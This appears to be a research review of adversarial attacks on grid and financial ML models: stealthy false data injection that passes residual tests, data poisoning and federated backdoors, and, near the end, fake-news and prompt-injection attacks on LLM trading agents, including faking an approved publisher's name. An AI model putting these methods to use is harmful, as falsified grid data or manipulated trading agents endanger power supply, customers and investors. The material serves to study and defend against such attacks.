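Chao and colleagues tested how false weather data would affect a plan to restore power to a 123-bus local network that faults had split into four microgrids. The forecasting models read 72 hours of past data. At seven of the buses, the attack altered only the few weather entries that most affected the forecast. A planning program then used the corrupted forecasts to produce a restoration sequence, and a separate power-flow model checked whether each stage would work under the actual loads.

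| Microgrid | Altered entries needed | Stage that failed | Share of demand left unrestored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No failure | None | 0% |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 22% |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 1% |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 81% |

A standard attack that changed 72 entries did about as much damage to microgrids 2 and 4 and none to microgrid 3. So the choice of entries mattered more than their number, and a check that looks for widespread changes in the weather data could miss an attack that changes only a few entries.

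Microgrid 4, however, failed even though the actual load at the second stage was 2,844 kilowatts, less than 1% above the planned 2,822. Forecasts for a small area are routinely off by more than that. The restoration failed because most of the generators in the model run at fixed outputs, so a single battery-style inverter has to make up any difference between planned and actual load, and after the first stage the model limits how fast that inverter can change its output. An error of 21 kilowatts did no harm in the first stage, when the limit did not apply. A plan this fragile could easily fail without an attacker. Chao and colleagues suggest keeping more of the flexible inverter's capacity in reserve for the later stages, which would help with both attacks and ordinary forecast errors.

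The amounts of power are also small. All of microgrid 4 draws about a hundredth of the 300 megawatts at which a US utility has to report a loss of load. The harm could still be serious if a hospital is waiting to be reconnected.

### How false data injection gets past the physical check

A grid has many more meters than it strictly needs, and state estimation uses the surplus to correct errors. In its simplest form, it assumes that

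z = Hx + e,

where z is the list of readings, x is the state (the voltage angle at each bus, which determines how power flows), e is random meter error, and H is a table of numbers, fixed by the layout and properties of the lines, that converts states into readings. The estimator picks the state x̂ that fits the readings best. What remains unexplained, z − Hx̂, is called the residual. Bad-data detection raises an alarm if the residual is larger than meter error would normally produce:

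‖z − Hx̂‖ > η, for some threshold η.

For example, two parallel lines might run between the same two substations. If the difference in voltage angle between the substations is x, one line carries 10x megawatts and the other 20x. The meters read 10.1 and 19.9. The best fit is x̂ = 0.998, which predicts flows of 9.98 and 19.96, so the residuals are 0.12 and −0.06. If an attacker adds 5 to the first reading only, the best fit moves to 1.098. The residuals jump to 4.12 and −2.06 and set off the alarm, because no single value of x fits both readings closely.

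A cleverer attacker adds 5 to the first reading and 10 to the second, which is exactly what the meters would show if x were larger by 0.5. The estimate rises to 1.498, and the residuals are 0.12 and −0.06 again. In general, if the attacker picks a false change of state c and adds a = Hc to the readings, the estimate becomes x̂ + c and the residual becomes

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂.

The c cancels. The test can't see the attack however large c is, because the false readings describe a grid that could physically exist.

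Real estimators use nonlinear equations, and an attack built for the linear version generally leaves traces in them. But an attacker who knows the full equations can calculate the exact readings that a false state would produce. In *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, a November study of several datasets and simulated grids, Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026) used this method to shift one voltage angle on the 14-bus system by 4 degrees without triggering an alarm. The standard test statistic averaged 43.6 with and without the attack. On the 118-bus system, the shift was 4.02 degrees, and the statistic stayed at 417, below its threshold of 539.

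The attacker needs an accurate H and control of every meter whose reading the false state would change. Someone with that much access to a utility's network might do more damage by opening circuit breakers directly, as attackers did in Ukraine in 2015.

### Why image-style attacks fail on a grid

False data injection of the form a = Hc defeats a physical check and involves no machine learning. It becomes an evasion attack when the operator also runs a learned detector, a model trained to recognise false readings, and the attacker has to fool that too. A learned detector can catch an injection that leaves the residual unchanged, because a physically possible state may still be unusual. For example, an angle difference of 1.5 at three in the morning looks suspicious if the difference has always been about 1 at that hour.

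Early studies borrowed their methods from image recognition. In an August 2026 draft from an IEEE task force, *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems*, Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues explain why these methods work badly on a grid. They reproduce a comparison in which researchers applied the same gradient method to an image classifier and to a detector of false data injection. The attack's success rate against the classifier climbed quickly while the pictures still looked normal. Its success rate against the grid detector stayed low, and the steadily growing residual crossed the alarm threshold before the attack had much chance of success.

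The set S of allowed changes in the evasion formula is much smaller here. To leave the residual unchanged, an attacker can only add changes of the form Hc. The nonlinear 14-bus model of Hoque and colleagues has 72 measurements but only 27 state variables, so the attacker can freely choose 27 quantities instead of 72. A perturbation chosen without regard to physics will almost certainly have a component outside that set, and the physical check detects that component.

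Researchers have found ways to evade the learned detector too. They start with an injection that already passes the residual test and adjust it, within the physical constraint, until the detector also accepts it. According to Zografopoulos and colleagues, this can defeat both checks, but the more reliably the adjusted attack evades the detector, the less it generally preserves of the original false state. In the example of the two parallel lines, the attacker can choose only one number, c, so the only way to make the attack less suspicious is to falsify the state less. On a larger grid, the attacker can adjust other angles to disguise the important one, which makes this trade-off milder.

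Because of this trade-off, a high attack success rate on a grid doesn't necessarily indicate severe harm. It may mean only that the detector accepted attacks too weak to have any effect, whereas on an image classifier it means that the attacker achieved their goal.

### How good are the detectors to begin with?

Hoque and colleagues trained a detector on recordings of network traffic and electrical measurements from a small smart-grid set-up, cut into 1,529 half-second windows. The detector sorted each window into normal operation or one of five kinds of attack, including ransomware and false data injection. They scored it by macro-F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, averages the result over the categories, and equals 1 for a perfect detector.

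The detector scored 0.96 when the windows were shuffled at random into training and test sets. But each window resembles the one half a second before it, so shuffling puts near-copies of the test data into the training set. When the detector was trained on earlier windows and tested on later ones, it averaged 0.88, and it scored 0.80 on the final quarter of the recordings. Four other types of model also lost between 0.05 and 0.12, and the one with the highest shuffled score, 0.99, lost the most. Even the lower scores may be too high, because each attack came from a separate recording session and a model could learn to recognise the session instead of the attack.

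Hoque and colleagues then let an attacker change each of the detector's inputs by up to a tenth of a standard deviation. The score fell from 0.96 to 0.67 when the attacker could adapt the electrical measurements to the detector's answers, and to 0.34 when the attacker could change the network features too. Nobody could carry out these attacks on a real grid as described, because the attacker edits the detector's inputs directly, whether or not any physical state or real network traffic could produce them. The results are best read as a lower limit on the detector's performance against changes of that size.

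Adversarial training raised the two scores to 0.82 and 0.55. Randomised smoothing brought the score under the adaptive attack to 0.80, but the detector then raised a false alarm on 9.1% of normal windows. With half-second windows, that is a false alarm every five or six seconds, too many for any control room to tolerate.

### Attacks that obey the physics

For a fairer test, Hoque and colleagues moved to a simulated 14-bus grid and allowed only injections of the form a = Hc. A detector trained on 1,200 normal and 1,200 attacked states scored 0.97. When an optimiser varied c to find the injections that the detector rated least suspicious, the score dropped to 0.33. With equal numbers of normal and attacked cases, a detector that never raised an alarm would also score 0.33.

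That result is less damning than it looks, because the attack formula limits how large c can be but not how small. The optimiser could have succeeded partly by choosing attacks too small to matter. A second version rules this out by holding a meaningful error constant in one part of the state and letting the optimiser adjust only the rest, on a grid where some lines have no meters. The detector still caught only 26% of the injections. The physical constraint therefore rules out crude attacks, but a well-informed attacker can satisfy it.

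Adversarial training also helped here, provided that the added examples were physically feasible. The detector then caught 53% of the injections, double the previous rate, while its score on ordinary data fell from 0.89 to 0.84. The improvement is worthwhile, but the operator would still miss almost half of the attacks.

A detector's inputs also limit which attacks it can catch. Hoque and colleagues tested one on real control-system traffic, using only message headers, which record who sent what kind of message and when. It caught 98% of attacks that blocked reports and 87% of those that replayed old messages. When attackers changed the value inside a message, it caught between 11% and 35%, depending on the method. The headers don't contain that value, so a better model would not fix this. The detector also raised about six false alarms per eight-hour shift.

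### Slow ramps

The residual test checks the readings from one moment at a time. An operator could also watch how the estimated state changes, since a voltage angle that jumps by 4 degrees from one moment to the next is suspicious even if the readings at each moment agree with each other. An attacker could try to avoid this check by introducing the error gradually.

Hoque and colleagues compared two detectors against such ramps. A trend test predicts the next estimate from recent ones and adds up the prediction errors. A pattern test learns how the parts of the state normally vary together as demand rises and falls, then measures how far the current estimate is from that pattern. Both had a target false-alarm rate of 5%, and the figures below show the share of 50 attacks that each test caught.

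| Error added at each step | Trend test, 14 buses | Pattern test, 14 buses | Trend test, 118 buses | Pattern test, 118 buses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10° | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.05° | 60% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| 0.02° | 10% | 100% | 14% | 48% |

The trend test misses slow ramps because the drift gradually becomes part of the trend it uses for comparison. The pattern test does better because it responds to the total error, however slowly that error built up. Combining the two tests didn't help on the larger grid, where together they caught 40% of the slowest ramps, fewer than the pattern test caught alone.

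The 48% does not mean that half of these attackers could introduce a large error undetected, because the simulations on the larger grid lasted only 40 steps. At 0.02 degrees per step, an attacker needs 200 steps to reach the 4 degrees of the earlier attack. On the smaller grid, the pattern test reacts once the error reaches about 0.36 degrees. Hoque and colleagues didn't work out that threshold for the larger grid, so it remains unclear how large an error an attacker could build up there before the test reacted.

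An attacker can make false readings nearly invisible to the pattern test by coordinating them at several buses so that the whole state still follows the normal pattern. It is hard to do this while also pursuing a particular goal. On the 14-bus grid, when an error affected a single coordinate of the state, an average of 88% of its squared size fell outside the normal pattern. The experiments also used artificial load profiles, and real demand may be less regular.

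### Attackers who don't know the grid

Most of the attacks above assume that the attacker knows H. Partial knowledge can be worse for an attacker than none. In the linear 14-bus simulations of Hoque and colleagues, attackers who knew part of the grid's layout were the easiest to catch, because they made large changes that didn't fit together. Two other papers from November 2026 cast doubt on whether keeping the layout secret is a good defence, though this result might suggest that it is.

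*Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid* (Islam, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who could only read and change the output of some of the sensors, and had no map of the grid, no details of its lines and no access to the operator's detectors. A model learned roughly how power and voltage move together from the history of those readings. A generative network (a model that produces realistic artificial data) then used these relationships to produce false readings that looked like normal operation.

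The test grid had 300 buses, with sensors at 87 of them, and its demand followed a year of hourly data from PJM, a large US grid operator. The attack evaded ten learned detectors 84% of the time, averaged over attackers who controlled 10%, 30%, 60% and all of the sensors. The best of seven older attacks evaded them 57% of the time. The new attack also passed the two standard residual tests 83% and 86% of the time. The learned detectors had trained on labelled examples of all eight attacks, so unfamiliarity with the new one doesn't explain the result. The strongest detector, which checks physical consistency as well as statistical patterns, still missed 74% of the attacks.

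The harm is harder to judge. Islam and colleagues added up the errors in the operator's estimate of demand at every bus and got about 4.1 gigawatts, or 22% of total demand. This sum counts errors in both directions, so it doesn't measure a shortage. If an attacker makes one town's demand look 100 megawatts too high and another's 100 megawatts too low, the sum is 200 megawatts although the estimate of total demand is right. Most of the errors cancelled in this way, and the average mistake in total generation would have been only about 15 megawatts in either direction. The operator could still send power to the wrong places and overload a line without noticing. Whether that would happen depends on how much spare capacity the lines have, and Islam and colleagues did not simulate the resulting dispatch.

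*HKD-ACPA* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who physically damages transmission lines, blocks the readings from the damaged area and falsifies a few readings just outside it. The attacker wants the model that locates damaged lines for the control center to miss some of them and raise false alarms about undamaged ones. The attacker knows the local part of the grid and has intercepted past outputs of the model, but sends it no queries. Ren and colleagues used those outputs to train a substitute model, then designed the false readings to fool the substitute.

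Altering at most nine readings, each by no more than 25%, lowered the detector's F1 score from 0.77 to 0.52 on the 30-bus system and from 0.75 to 0.63 on the 118-bus system. Random changes under the same limits lowered it to 0.72 and 0.71, so most of the drop came from the design of the attack. In eight of ten settings, the attack did more damage than two rival methods that could query the detector.

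Even before the attack, though, the detector found every damaged line in only 258 of 1,000 cases on the smaller system and 408 on the larger. The attack success rates of 74% and 46% refer to those cases alone. Ren and colleagues limit how many readings change and by how much, but they don't require the changes to take the form Hc. Given the task force's findings, a physical check might expose many of the changes, and Ren and colleagues recommend adding one.

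The attack by Islam and colleagues is more worrying for everyday operation than the one by Ren and colleagues, because it needs no physical sabotage and usually passes the residual test. However, it requires months of readings from compromised sensors and the ability to rewrite them, which is itself a serious intrusion. The attack by Ren and colleagues matters only once lines are down, when it could delay repairs by sending crews to the wrong place.

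### Moving-target defence

Adversarial training produces a detector that stays the same after deployment. Zografopoulos and colleagues consider this a particular problem for power grids, where monitoring runs continuously for years and an intruder has time to study the detector and design an attack around it. They favour moving-target defence, in which the operator keeps changing something the attacker relies on.

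The most distinctive version changes the grid itself. Some devices can alter a line's reactance, which affects how much power the line carries for a given difference in voltage angle. Suppose the operator of the two parallel lines adjusts the second one so that it carries 22x instead of 20x. The attacker doesn't know this and again adds 5 and 10 to the readings. With the same meter errors as before, the residuals change from 0.12 and −0.06 to 0.50 and −0.23, because the added amounts match the old grid but don't fully match the new one.

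In the example, a 10% change in one line roughly quadrupled the residual, though whether that sets off the alarm depends on how noisy the meters are. A bigger change would give a clearer signal, but it would also push power away from the cheapest routes, and the operator would pay for that every hour, whether or not anyone is attacking.

Operators can apply the same idea to their software. They can change network addresses and communication routes so that an intruder has more trouble finding the right devices, or they can run a pool of different detectors and combine their votes, since an attack designed to fool one detector often fails against another. Zografopoulos and colleagues describe a combined system in which small changes to the lines support a pool of detectors, so the operator needs fewer detectors, less adversarial training and less costly adjustments to the grid. They call the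 approach promising but give no detection rates or costs.

Moving-target defence should hinder the attack that Islam and colleagues describe, because the attacker's model learned from months of readings on a network that never changed. But the attacker could retrain the model on new readings, so the defence will work only if the grid changes faster than the attacker can collect enough of them.

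## What can corrupted training data do to a power grid's models?

Unlike falsified live readings, corrupted training data keep causing errors until someone retrains the model. Even so, researchers have studied poisoning of grid models much less than evasion. In *Data Poisoning*, a review of attacks on power-grid models, Agah, Mohammadi and colleagues (2024) attribute this to a common assumption that training data are secure.

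Papers on power grids also use the term "topology poisoning", which usually means falsifying live data about which lines and switches are in service, so that the operator works from a wrong map of the network. This is a form of false data injection and doesn't involve training data.

### Who could corrupt the data

The assumption that training data is secure is weakest for data from outside the utility. Models that detect electricity theft learn from meters that customers can physically access. A customer who under-reports from the start could lead such a model to treat the false readings as normal, though one household has little influence on a model trained on thousands. Suppliers of weather or demand data have more influence. In a 2019 experiment that Agah and colleagues describe, corrupting either the temperatures or the past demand in the training data distorted a load forecast, even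 with detectors in place.

In federated learning, the threat is a compromised participant, such as a building or another utility.

The evidence on all of these routes comes from offline experiments, none of which poisoned a model that a utility was running. Several used real records of electricity use, but the researchers simulated the attacks and any effects on the grid.

### Costly dispatches and impossible ones

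Optimal power flow is the calculation that finds the cheapest safe dispatch, which is how much each generator should produce to meet demand without any generator or line exceeding its limits. Operators often repeat it every 15 minutes with conventional solvers, which are reliable but slow. Researchers have therefore trained neural networks to predict a dispatch directly from demand.

Suppose a city needs 100 megawatts. A distant plant charges €20 per megawatt-hour, but its line can carry only 60 megawatts, and a local plant charges €50. The cheapest safe dispatch takes 60 megawatts from the distant plant and 40 from the local one, for €3,200 an hour. A model that splits the load evenly wastes €300 an hour. If it instead assigns 80 megawatts to the distant plant and 20 to the local one, it appears to save €600 an hour but overloads the line by a third.

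In *Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on Feasibility and Optimality*, Agah, Li and Mohammadi (2025) poisoned the training data of three kinds of neural network, each designed to avoid impossible dispatches in a different way.

The penalty-based design adds a penalty to the training loss whenever a dispatch breaks a limit. The network learns to avoid violations on the training examples, but nothing prevents it from breaking a limit after training.

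The post-repair design predicts part of the dispatch and calculates the rest from the equations that balance supply and demand. It then adjusts the result in small steps, typically ten, to bring it within the limits, but the result may still be outside them after the last step.

In the direct-mapping design, the network only picks a point inside a simple box. A fixed formula then converts any point in the box into a dispatch that satisfies every limit.

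The attacker altered the demand figures in the training data to make the networks dispatch more generation than necessary. In the results below, the cost gap is the difference in cost from the cheapest safe dispatch, as a percentage of that dispatch's cost. The violation is the average distance to the nearest dispatch that would work. The paper gives no unit for this distance.

| Design | Cost gap, clean | Cost gap, poisoned | Violation, clean | Violation, poisoned |
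|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty-based | 11% | 220% | 0.06 | 30.0 |
| Post-repair | 2% | 277% | 0.10 | 33.3 |
| Direct mapping | 4% | 11% | 0 | 0 |

The cost gap hardly matters for the first two designs, because the grid could not run their dispatches. An operator who followed them could overload lines or fail to balance supply and demand. With direct mapping, the attack only wasted money, because the formula that enforces the limits isn't learned, so poisoning can't change it. But the formula guarantees a safe dispatch only if the live data is accurate. If an attacker falsifies the current demand, the formula produces a dispatch that is safe for the false demand but possibly not for the real one.

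These figures are close to a worst case, because the attacker knew the training data and roughly how the networks worked, and could change each demand value by up to 75%. Agah and colleagues accept that operators would notice values that had doubled or dropped to zero, but argue that a 75% change would be hard to spot in their data because most of the values were very small. In a utility's own records, a town whose demand had risen by 75% would stand out. Simply comparing total generation with total demand would also expose the change if a training example included the solver's dispatch and the attacker changed only the demand. The two totals have to be equal in the study's simplified grid model, which ignores losses in the lines.

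The experiment was small, too, with 200 examples from a simulated 200-bus grid.

### One bad participant in a federated forecast

In *Towards secure federated learning for energy forecasting under adversarial attacks*, Sievers, Kumbhani and colleagues (2026) trained forecasting models on three years of half-hourly data from 20 Australian homes with solar panels. They paired the homes for training and poisoned the data from one home in each pair.

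Some attackers added random noise. Others used a second neural network to find structured changes that would most increase a substitute model's error. Both kinds of change had the same size limit. The attackers corrupted either the whole day, to make the forecasts worse in general, or only 10:30 to 12:30, to plant a backdoor. The table shows how much the honest homes' forecast error rose under the largest changes, counting only the two targeted hours for the backdoors.

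| Forecast | Random, whole day | Structured, whole day | Random backdoor | Structured backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household demand | 20% | 46% | 14% | 9% |
| Solar output | 41% | 131% | 18% | 48% |
| Demand minus solar | 27% | 27% | 24% | 26% |

Structured changes damaged solar forecasts far more than random noise did. Sievers and colleagues suggest that random errors partly cancel out when the server averages the updates, and that structured errors carry over easily between homes whose solar output follows the same pattern. For household demand, however, random noise made the more harmful backdoor. For demand minus solar, structured changes were about twice as harmful as noise at a medium size (49% against 22%) but no worse at the largest size. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, because the study used only 20 homes.

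In this attack, the time of day triggers the backdoor, so the attacker doesn't have to do anything after planting it. The backdoor stayed fairly well hidden in the forecasts of household demand, where it raised the error outside the trigger hours by only 2% to 5%. The backdoor in the solar forecasts was the most harmful but also the easiest to notice, because it raised the error outside the trigger hours by 17% to 25%.

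The most reliable single defence was local retraining, in which each honest home trains the joint model further on its own data. After structured poisoning, this brought the error of solar forecasts to 2% below that of the clean joint model, and the error of household demand forecasts to 11% below. This suggests that a model shared by two homes was probably not a good fit for either. The paper doesn't compare these results with a clean model retrained in the same way, so some of the damage may have remained.

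The server can also test each update on trusted data and give less weight to those that perform badly. That cut the rise in solar error from 131% to 2% for structured poisoning, but only from 41% to 17% for random noise. It did little against the backdoor in demand minus solar, where the midday error was still 21% above normal. An update that is wrong for two hours a day can probably still score well over the whole day.

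Training in groups of five instead of pairs cut the structured attack's effect on solar forecasts to 35%, because the attacker was a fifth of the group instead of half. A real scheme might have hundreds of participants, so the results for pairs are weak evidence of how much one household could affect it.

Tampering with the updates themselves can be much more destructive. In *Rethinking Federated Learning*, Manzoor, Shabiar and colleagues (2024) divided demand records from PJM among ten participants, one of which reversed parts of its updates. This model poisoning raised the average forecast error from 1.4% to 92.2%. They then kept the total amount of training the same but had the participants train for longer between exchanges, with 100 exchanges instead of 1,000, and the error under attack fell to 4.3%. The attacker had fewer chances to interfere, and the honest participants had more time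 to overwrite the damage by training on their own data, which fits the later success of local retraining in the Australian study.

An operator would notice a 92% error on the first day. A 4.3% error is three times the normal level, but an operator could blame it on unusual weather or a poor model, so it might last much longer.

Neither federated study simulated what an operator would do with the bad forecasts. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Intention*, designed backdoors to disrupt the operation of a simulated local network, not just to worsen its forecasts. Their method searches for the hours when a wrong forecast does the most harm. In one comparison, it distorted the forecast less than an older backdoor method but caused larger operating losses.

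### How explanation tools can help an attacker

Explanation tools estimate how much each input contributes to a model's output. Many use Shapley values, which measure the average change in the output when an input is added to each possible combination of the others. Utilities have good reasons to use these tools, including the EU AI Act's transparency requirements for high-risk systems. Outside auditors may see the results.

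An attacker could also use the same scores to choose which inputs to poison. *Attacking Learning-based Models in Smart Grids* (Sánchez Collado, 2026) tested this with 640 inputs on a model that sorts electrical signals into normal ones and 16 kinds of disturbance. The attacker wanted the model to mistake disturbances for normal signals.

| Inputs poisoned | Number of inputs | Accuracy | Disturbances labelled normal |
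|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 98.2% | 26 |
| Chosen at random | 160 | 69.5% | 1,063 |
| Ranked high by Shapley values | 160 | 79.7% | 1,056 |
| Ranked high by two explanation tools | 43 | 97.1% | 276 |

Random poisoning caused as many of the mistakes the attacker wanted as poisoning guided by Shapley values, but both reduced accuracy so much that any test would reveal them. Poisoning only the 43 inputs that two tools agreed on caused ten times as many mistakes as normal, while accuracy fell by about one percentage point. However, the number of mistakes varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 372. The experiment also did not test poisoning 43 random inputs for comparison, so the attack may have been stealthy mainly because it changed fewer inputs.

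A second test, on a detector of network intrusions in substations, gives clearer evidence because random and guided poisoning changed the same number of inputs. The clean detector misclassified 81 attacks as normal traffic. Poisoning eight random inputs raised this to 97, and poisoning the eight with the highest Shapley values raised it to 194, while accuracy stayed at about 99%. Another intrusion detector, for a different communication protocol, missed no attacks under any of the poisoning strategies.

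Sánchez Collado also tried poisoning that an attacker could carry out physically. According to the explanation tools, time stamps were the first detector's most important inputs, and substations often take their time from satellite signals, which an attacker can imitate. Shifting the time stamps within limits taken from an earlier laboratory attack on a commercial time server lowered accuracy from 99.5% to between 93.3% and 97.8%. But this changed 81% of the training records, so an attacker would have to keep imitating the signals for most of the time the utility was collecting the data.

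An attacker who targets the most influential inputs may also choose badly. Chowdhury, Li and Wang (2026), in *A Defense-Aware Explainable AI Framework for Feature-Level Vulnerability Analysis*, tested a neural substitute for optimal power flow. They changed one live input at a time, by as much as an anomaly detector would tolerate, and recorded the effect on the dispatch. On the 118-bus system, only 20% to 25% of the 10% most influential inputs were also among the 10% that allowed the most undetected damage. Inputs that strongly affect the dispatch are often closely tied to other readings, which makes a false value easier to detect.

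Chowdhury and colleagues got a better ranking by dividing each input's influence on the dispatch by its influence on a model of normal readings:

vulnerability = influence on the dispatch ÷ influence on the model of normal readings.

This ranking matched 70% to 75% of the most vulnerable inputs. The operator could use it to decide which meters to protect first, but an attacker could calculate it too, without knowing which detector the operator uses. The study didn't cover poisoning, but an attacker trying to poison training data would face the same trade-off if the utility screens that data for anomalies.

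### What would catch a poisoned model

Before using a model, a utility can backtest it by running it on past data and comparing its output with what happened. With clean test data, this should easily catch the 131% rise in solar error, but it is less useful against backdoors. Jean and Kuniyilh (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems*, planted a backdoor in a fault detector for a simulated 123-bus local network, so that it classified faults carrying a trigger as normal operation. On clean data, the detector's accuracy fell only from 0.87 to 0.84. A utility without a clean version of the detector could not measure that drop, and past data are unlikely to contain the trigger. Backtesting could still expose the midday backdoor in the Australian forecasts if the utility checked the error for each hour separately.

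Physical limits are the best protection for dispatch models. The operator can build them into the model, as direct mapping does, or test every proposed dispatch against the grid's equations before using it. Neither approach catches a dispatch that is safe but too expensive, although occasionally comparing the model's results with a conventional solver's would. Physical limits do little to protect forecasts. They can rule out a solar forecast above the panels' capacity, but a demand forecast that is 10% too low is still physically possible.

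An experienced operator would probably question a forecast like that on a hot day, especially if a second forecast from another supplier disagreed. Small, steady errors are harder to notice, and nobody can review thousands of training records by eye.

Reserve capacity limits the harm from a forecast error, whatever its cause, as long as the reserve is larger than the shortfall. Many operators set their reserves partly from past forecast errors, so a model that is always poor leads them to hold more, which costs money but helps prevent outages. A backdoor that activates only on the hottest evening of the year leaves no earlier errors to learn from, so the reserve will be no larger than usual when the forecast fails.

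## What can manipulated inputs do to trading, fraud and credit models?

Attackers of financial models are often legitimate users, whereas someone who wants to falsify a power grid's meter readings usually has to break into a system first. The models' inputs include traders' orders, card payments, loan applications, company accounts and rumours about shares, which almost anyone can publish. But each change has a financial cost. An order needs money behind it, and a fraudster who halves a payment to avoid suspicion steals only half as much. Altered inputs also have to look plausible, because banks and exchanges can reject records that make no sense.

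*When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks on financial AI into seventeen types. Six corrupt a model during training, four alter the inputs of a model in use (evasion), four manipulate the text that a language model reads, and three use deepfakes to get past identity checks. The survey leaves out model inversion because it covers privacy only where it affects other attacks. The four evasion types differ mainly in how the attacker calculates the change, for example in one step or in many. Severity depends more on which inputs an attacker can reach and how much money or effort each change takes.

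### Orders that distort a forecast

Exchanges publish an order book, which lists the outstanding offers to buy and sell a share at each price. Suppose the book holds an order to buy 100 shares at $9.00 and an order to sell 100 at $9.02. The size-weighted average, which weights each price by its number of shares, is $9.01. If a trader offers to sell another 200 shares at $9.02, the average rises to $9.015. A model that forecasts from this average then receives a higher price as input, although nobody has bought or sold anything.

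Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, trained models on averages of this kind. The models used one minute of 2019 Nasdaq data to predict whether the average would rise, fall or stay about the same ten seconds later. The attacker could add orders at the ten best prices on each side, backed by at most $100,000. The table shows the accuracy of a plain neural network. The random orders, for comparison, were backed by more than $2 million.

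| Share | No attack | Random orders | Designed orders | Average capital behind designed orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | 37% | 33% | 7% | $24,000 |
| General Electric | 37% | 34% | 10% | $24,000 |
| Nvidia | 36% | 34% | 28% | $50,000 |

The designed orders made up only 0.4% of the Ford and General Electric shares in the order book. They cost the attacker less than a dollar on average, because few orders led to a trade within a minute. Nvidia was harder to attack. Its shares traded less and cost about $180 at the time, compared with $9 for Ford, so an attacker could move the average only in coarse steps.

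This attacker knew the model and every order of the coming minute, which Goldblum and colleagues call entirely unrealistic. They then tried a fixed pattern of orders, computed in advance and applied to new data. It produced the prediction the attacker wanted in 10% to 40% of the Ford cases that the models otherwise predicted correctly. The pattern often worked on models it wasn't tuned to, so an attacker might not need to know a rival's model.

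Even before the attack, the models were barely better than random guessing, which is right a third of the time. Goldblum and colleagues also didn't simulate any trades by the victim, so the experiment measured the models' sensitivity but not financial losses. Some of the patterns resembled spoofing, in which a trader fakes supply or demand by placing orders they intend to cancel. Spoofing has been illegal in the United States since 2010, but a regulator would find a pattern this small harder to spot than spoofing by a human trader.

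### Small changes to a price feed

An attacker who controls the data feed can manipulate a trading program without placing orders. *Taking Over the Stock Market* (Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues, 2020) studied an attacker who alters the prices that a trading program receives from its broker. The attacker could be the broker, someone who has hacked the broker, or someone who intercepts the connection. Three neural networks used 25 minutes of prices for large US companies to predict whether a share would rise or fall over the next five minutes, and they were right about two-thirds of the time.

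The attacker can't know future prices, so Nehemya and colleagues computed one fixed pattern of changes from three days of trading in January 2018 and added it to prices from the next six weeks. The changes averaged about 0.02% of the share price, or less than four cents on a $141 share. With them, the three networks predicted a rise more than 92% of the time on average, while random changes of the same size had almost no effect. A pattern computed for one network also worked on the other two, probably because the same code prepared the data for all three.

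Half of the test cases were real rises, so a network that nearly always predicts a rise is right about half the time. The attack therefore removes the network's advantage without making it reliably wrong. Somebody who knew the program was about to buy could still profit, but Nehemya and colleagues measured predictions, not returns.

They also found that adversarial training worked badly. In the strongest version they describe, the share of forced predictions fell only to about 70%, and accuracy on honest data dropped from almost 70% to just under 60%. A simpler defence is to compare prices from several brokers, although a trader has to pay for each feed and honest feeds sometimes disagree.

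### Altered tweets

Both experiments are several years old and used small models that the researchers built themselves. Later work covers text inputs, which an attacker can supply without trading or hacking a broker.

*A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tested an attack on three models that predicted share prices from past prices and tweets. The attacker couldn't edit other people's tweets but could quote them with one word replaced by a near-synonym. This reversed 12% to 20% of the predictions the models had got right, compared with 5% to 12% for random replacements.

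In a two-year trading simulation with one of the models, an investor who started with $10,000 ended with $4,300 under attack and $7,500 without the attack. Because the strategy lost a quarter of its money even without the attack, the result is weak evidence about strategies that a firm would actually use.

### Trading agents that read the news

Robinhood, Interactive Brokers and other brokers now let customers connect AI agents that trade for them. These agents are language models that read prices and news, then decide whether to buy, sell or hold. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, tested one on 15 US shares over about 10,000 decisions. It ran on GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model, and followed a fixed trading policy. The attacker could only publish text that reached the agent's news feed.

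Fabricated news changed the agent's decision 62% of the time. Prompt injection, in which the text contains instructions meant to override the agent's own, did so only 14% of the time. The agent's policy is to act on news, so a false report can succeed without the agent breaking any of its rules.

Small changes in wording could stop an attack from working. In a test on one share, a false report that an executive had been arrested changed every decision, but it had no effect once Wang and Saxena removed its named source or its urgent tone. Real breaking news has the same features, so a filter that blocked reports with them would also hide real events from the agent. The effect of an attack also depended on the agent's original decision. A fake panel of technical indicators changed 91% of hold decisions but only 12% of buy decisions.

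Larger models did not reliably resist the attacks. GPT-5 changed its decision in 45% of tests with five strong attacks, about the same as the older GPT-4o. When the false items looked like ordinary headlines, four models from three companies changed their decisions in 46% to 72% of trials. These trials used the 12 fakes that had worked best on the original agent, so a typical fake would succeed less often. GPT-5 was more than a year old when the study appeared, and newer models may do better.

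Splitting the work between several agents cut the attack success rate from 75% to 9% when three analysts reported separately to an aggregator, which then advised the trader. When the analysts debated each other first, the rate was still 74%, because the debate tended to turn the false report into a consensus.

Another possible defence is to accept news only from approved publishers. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) tested this on a language model that estimates probabilities for prediction-market questions. Five fabricated articles raised its estimates by 21.5 percentage points on average. A list of approved publishers removed the effect, but almost all of the effect returned when the attacker put an approved publisher's name on the articles. Such a list protects an agent only if the agent can verify an article's source.

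Other studies report lower success rates. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, describes an attack called AutoRedTrader that used the agent's reactions to refine its fake news. Only 26.7% of the items changed a trade. The test used Bitcoin data and a different agent, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. In another test described in the survey, a rival shifted pricing agents' prices by changing only how true market data was presented.

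### Payments and loans that have to add up

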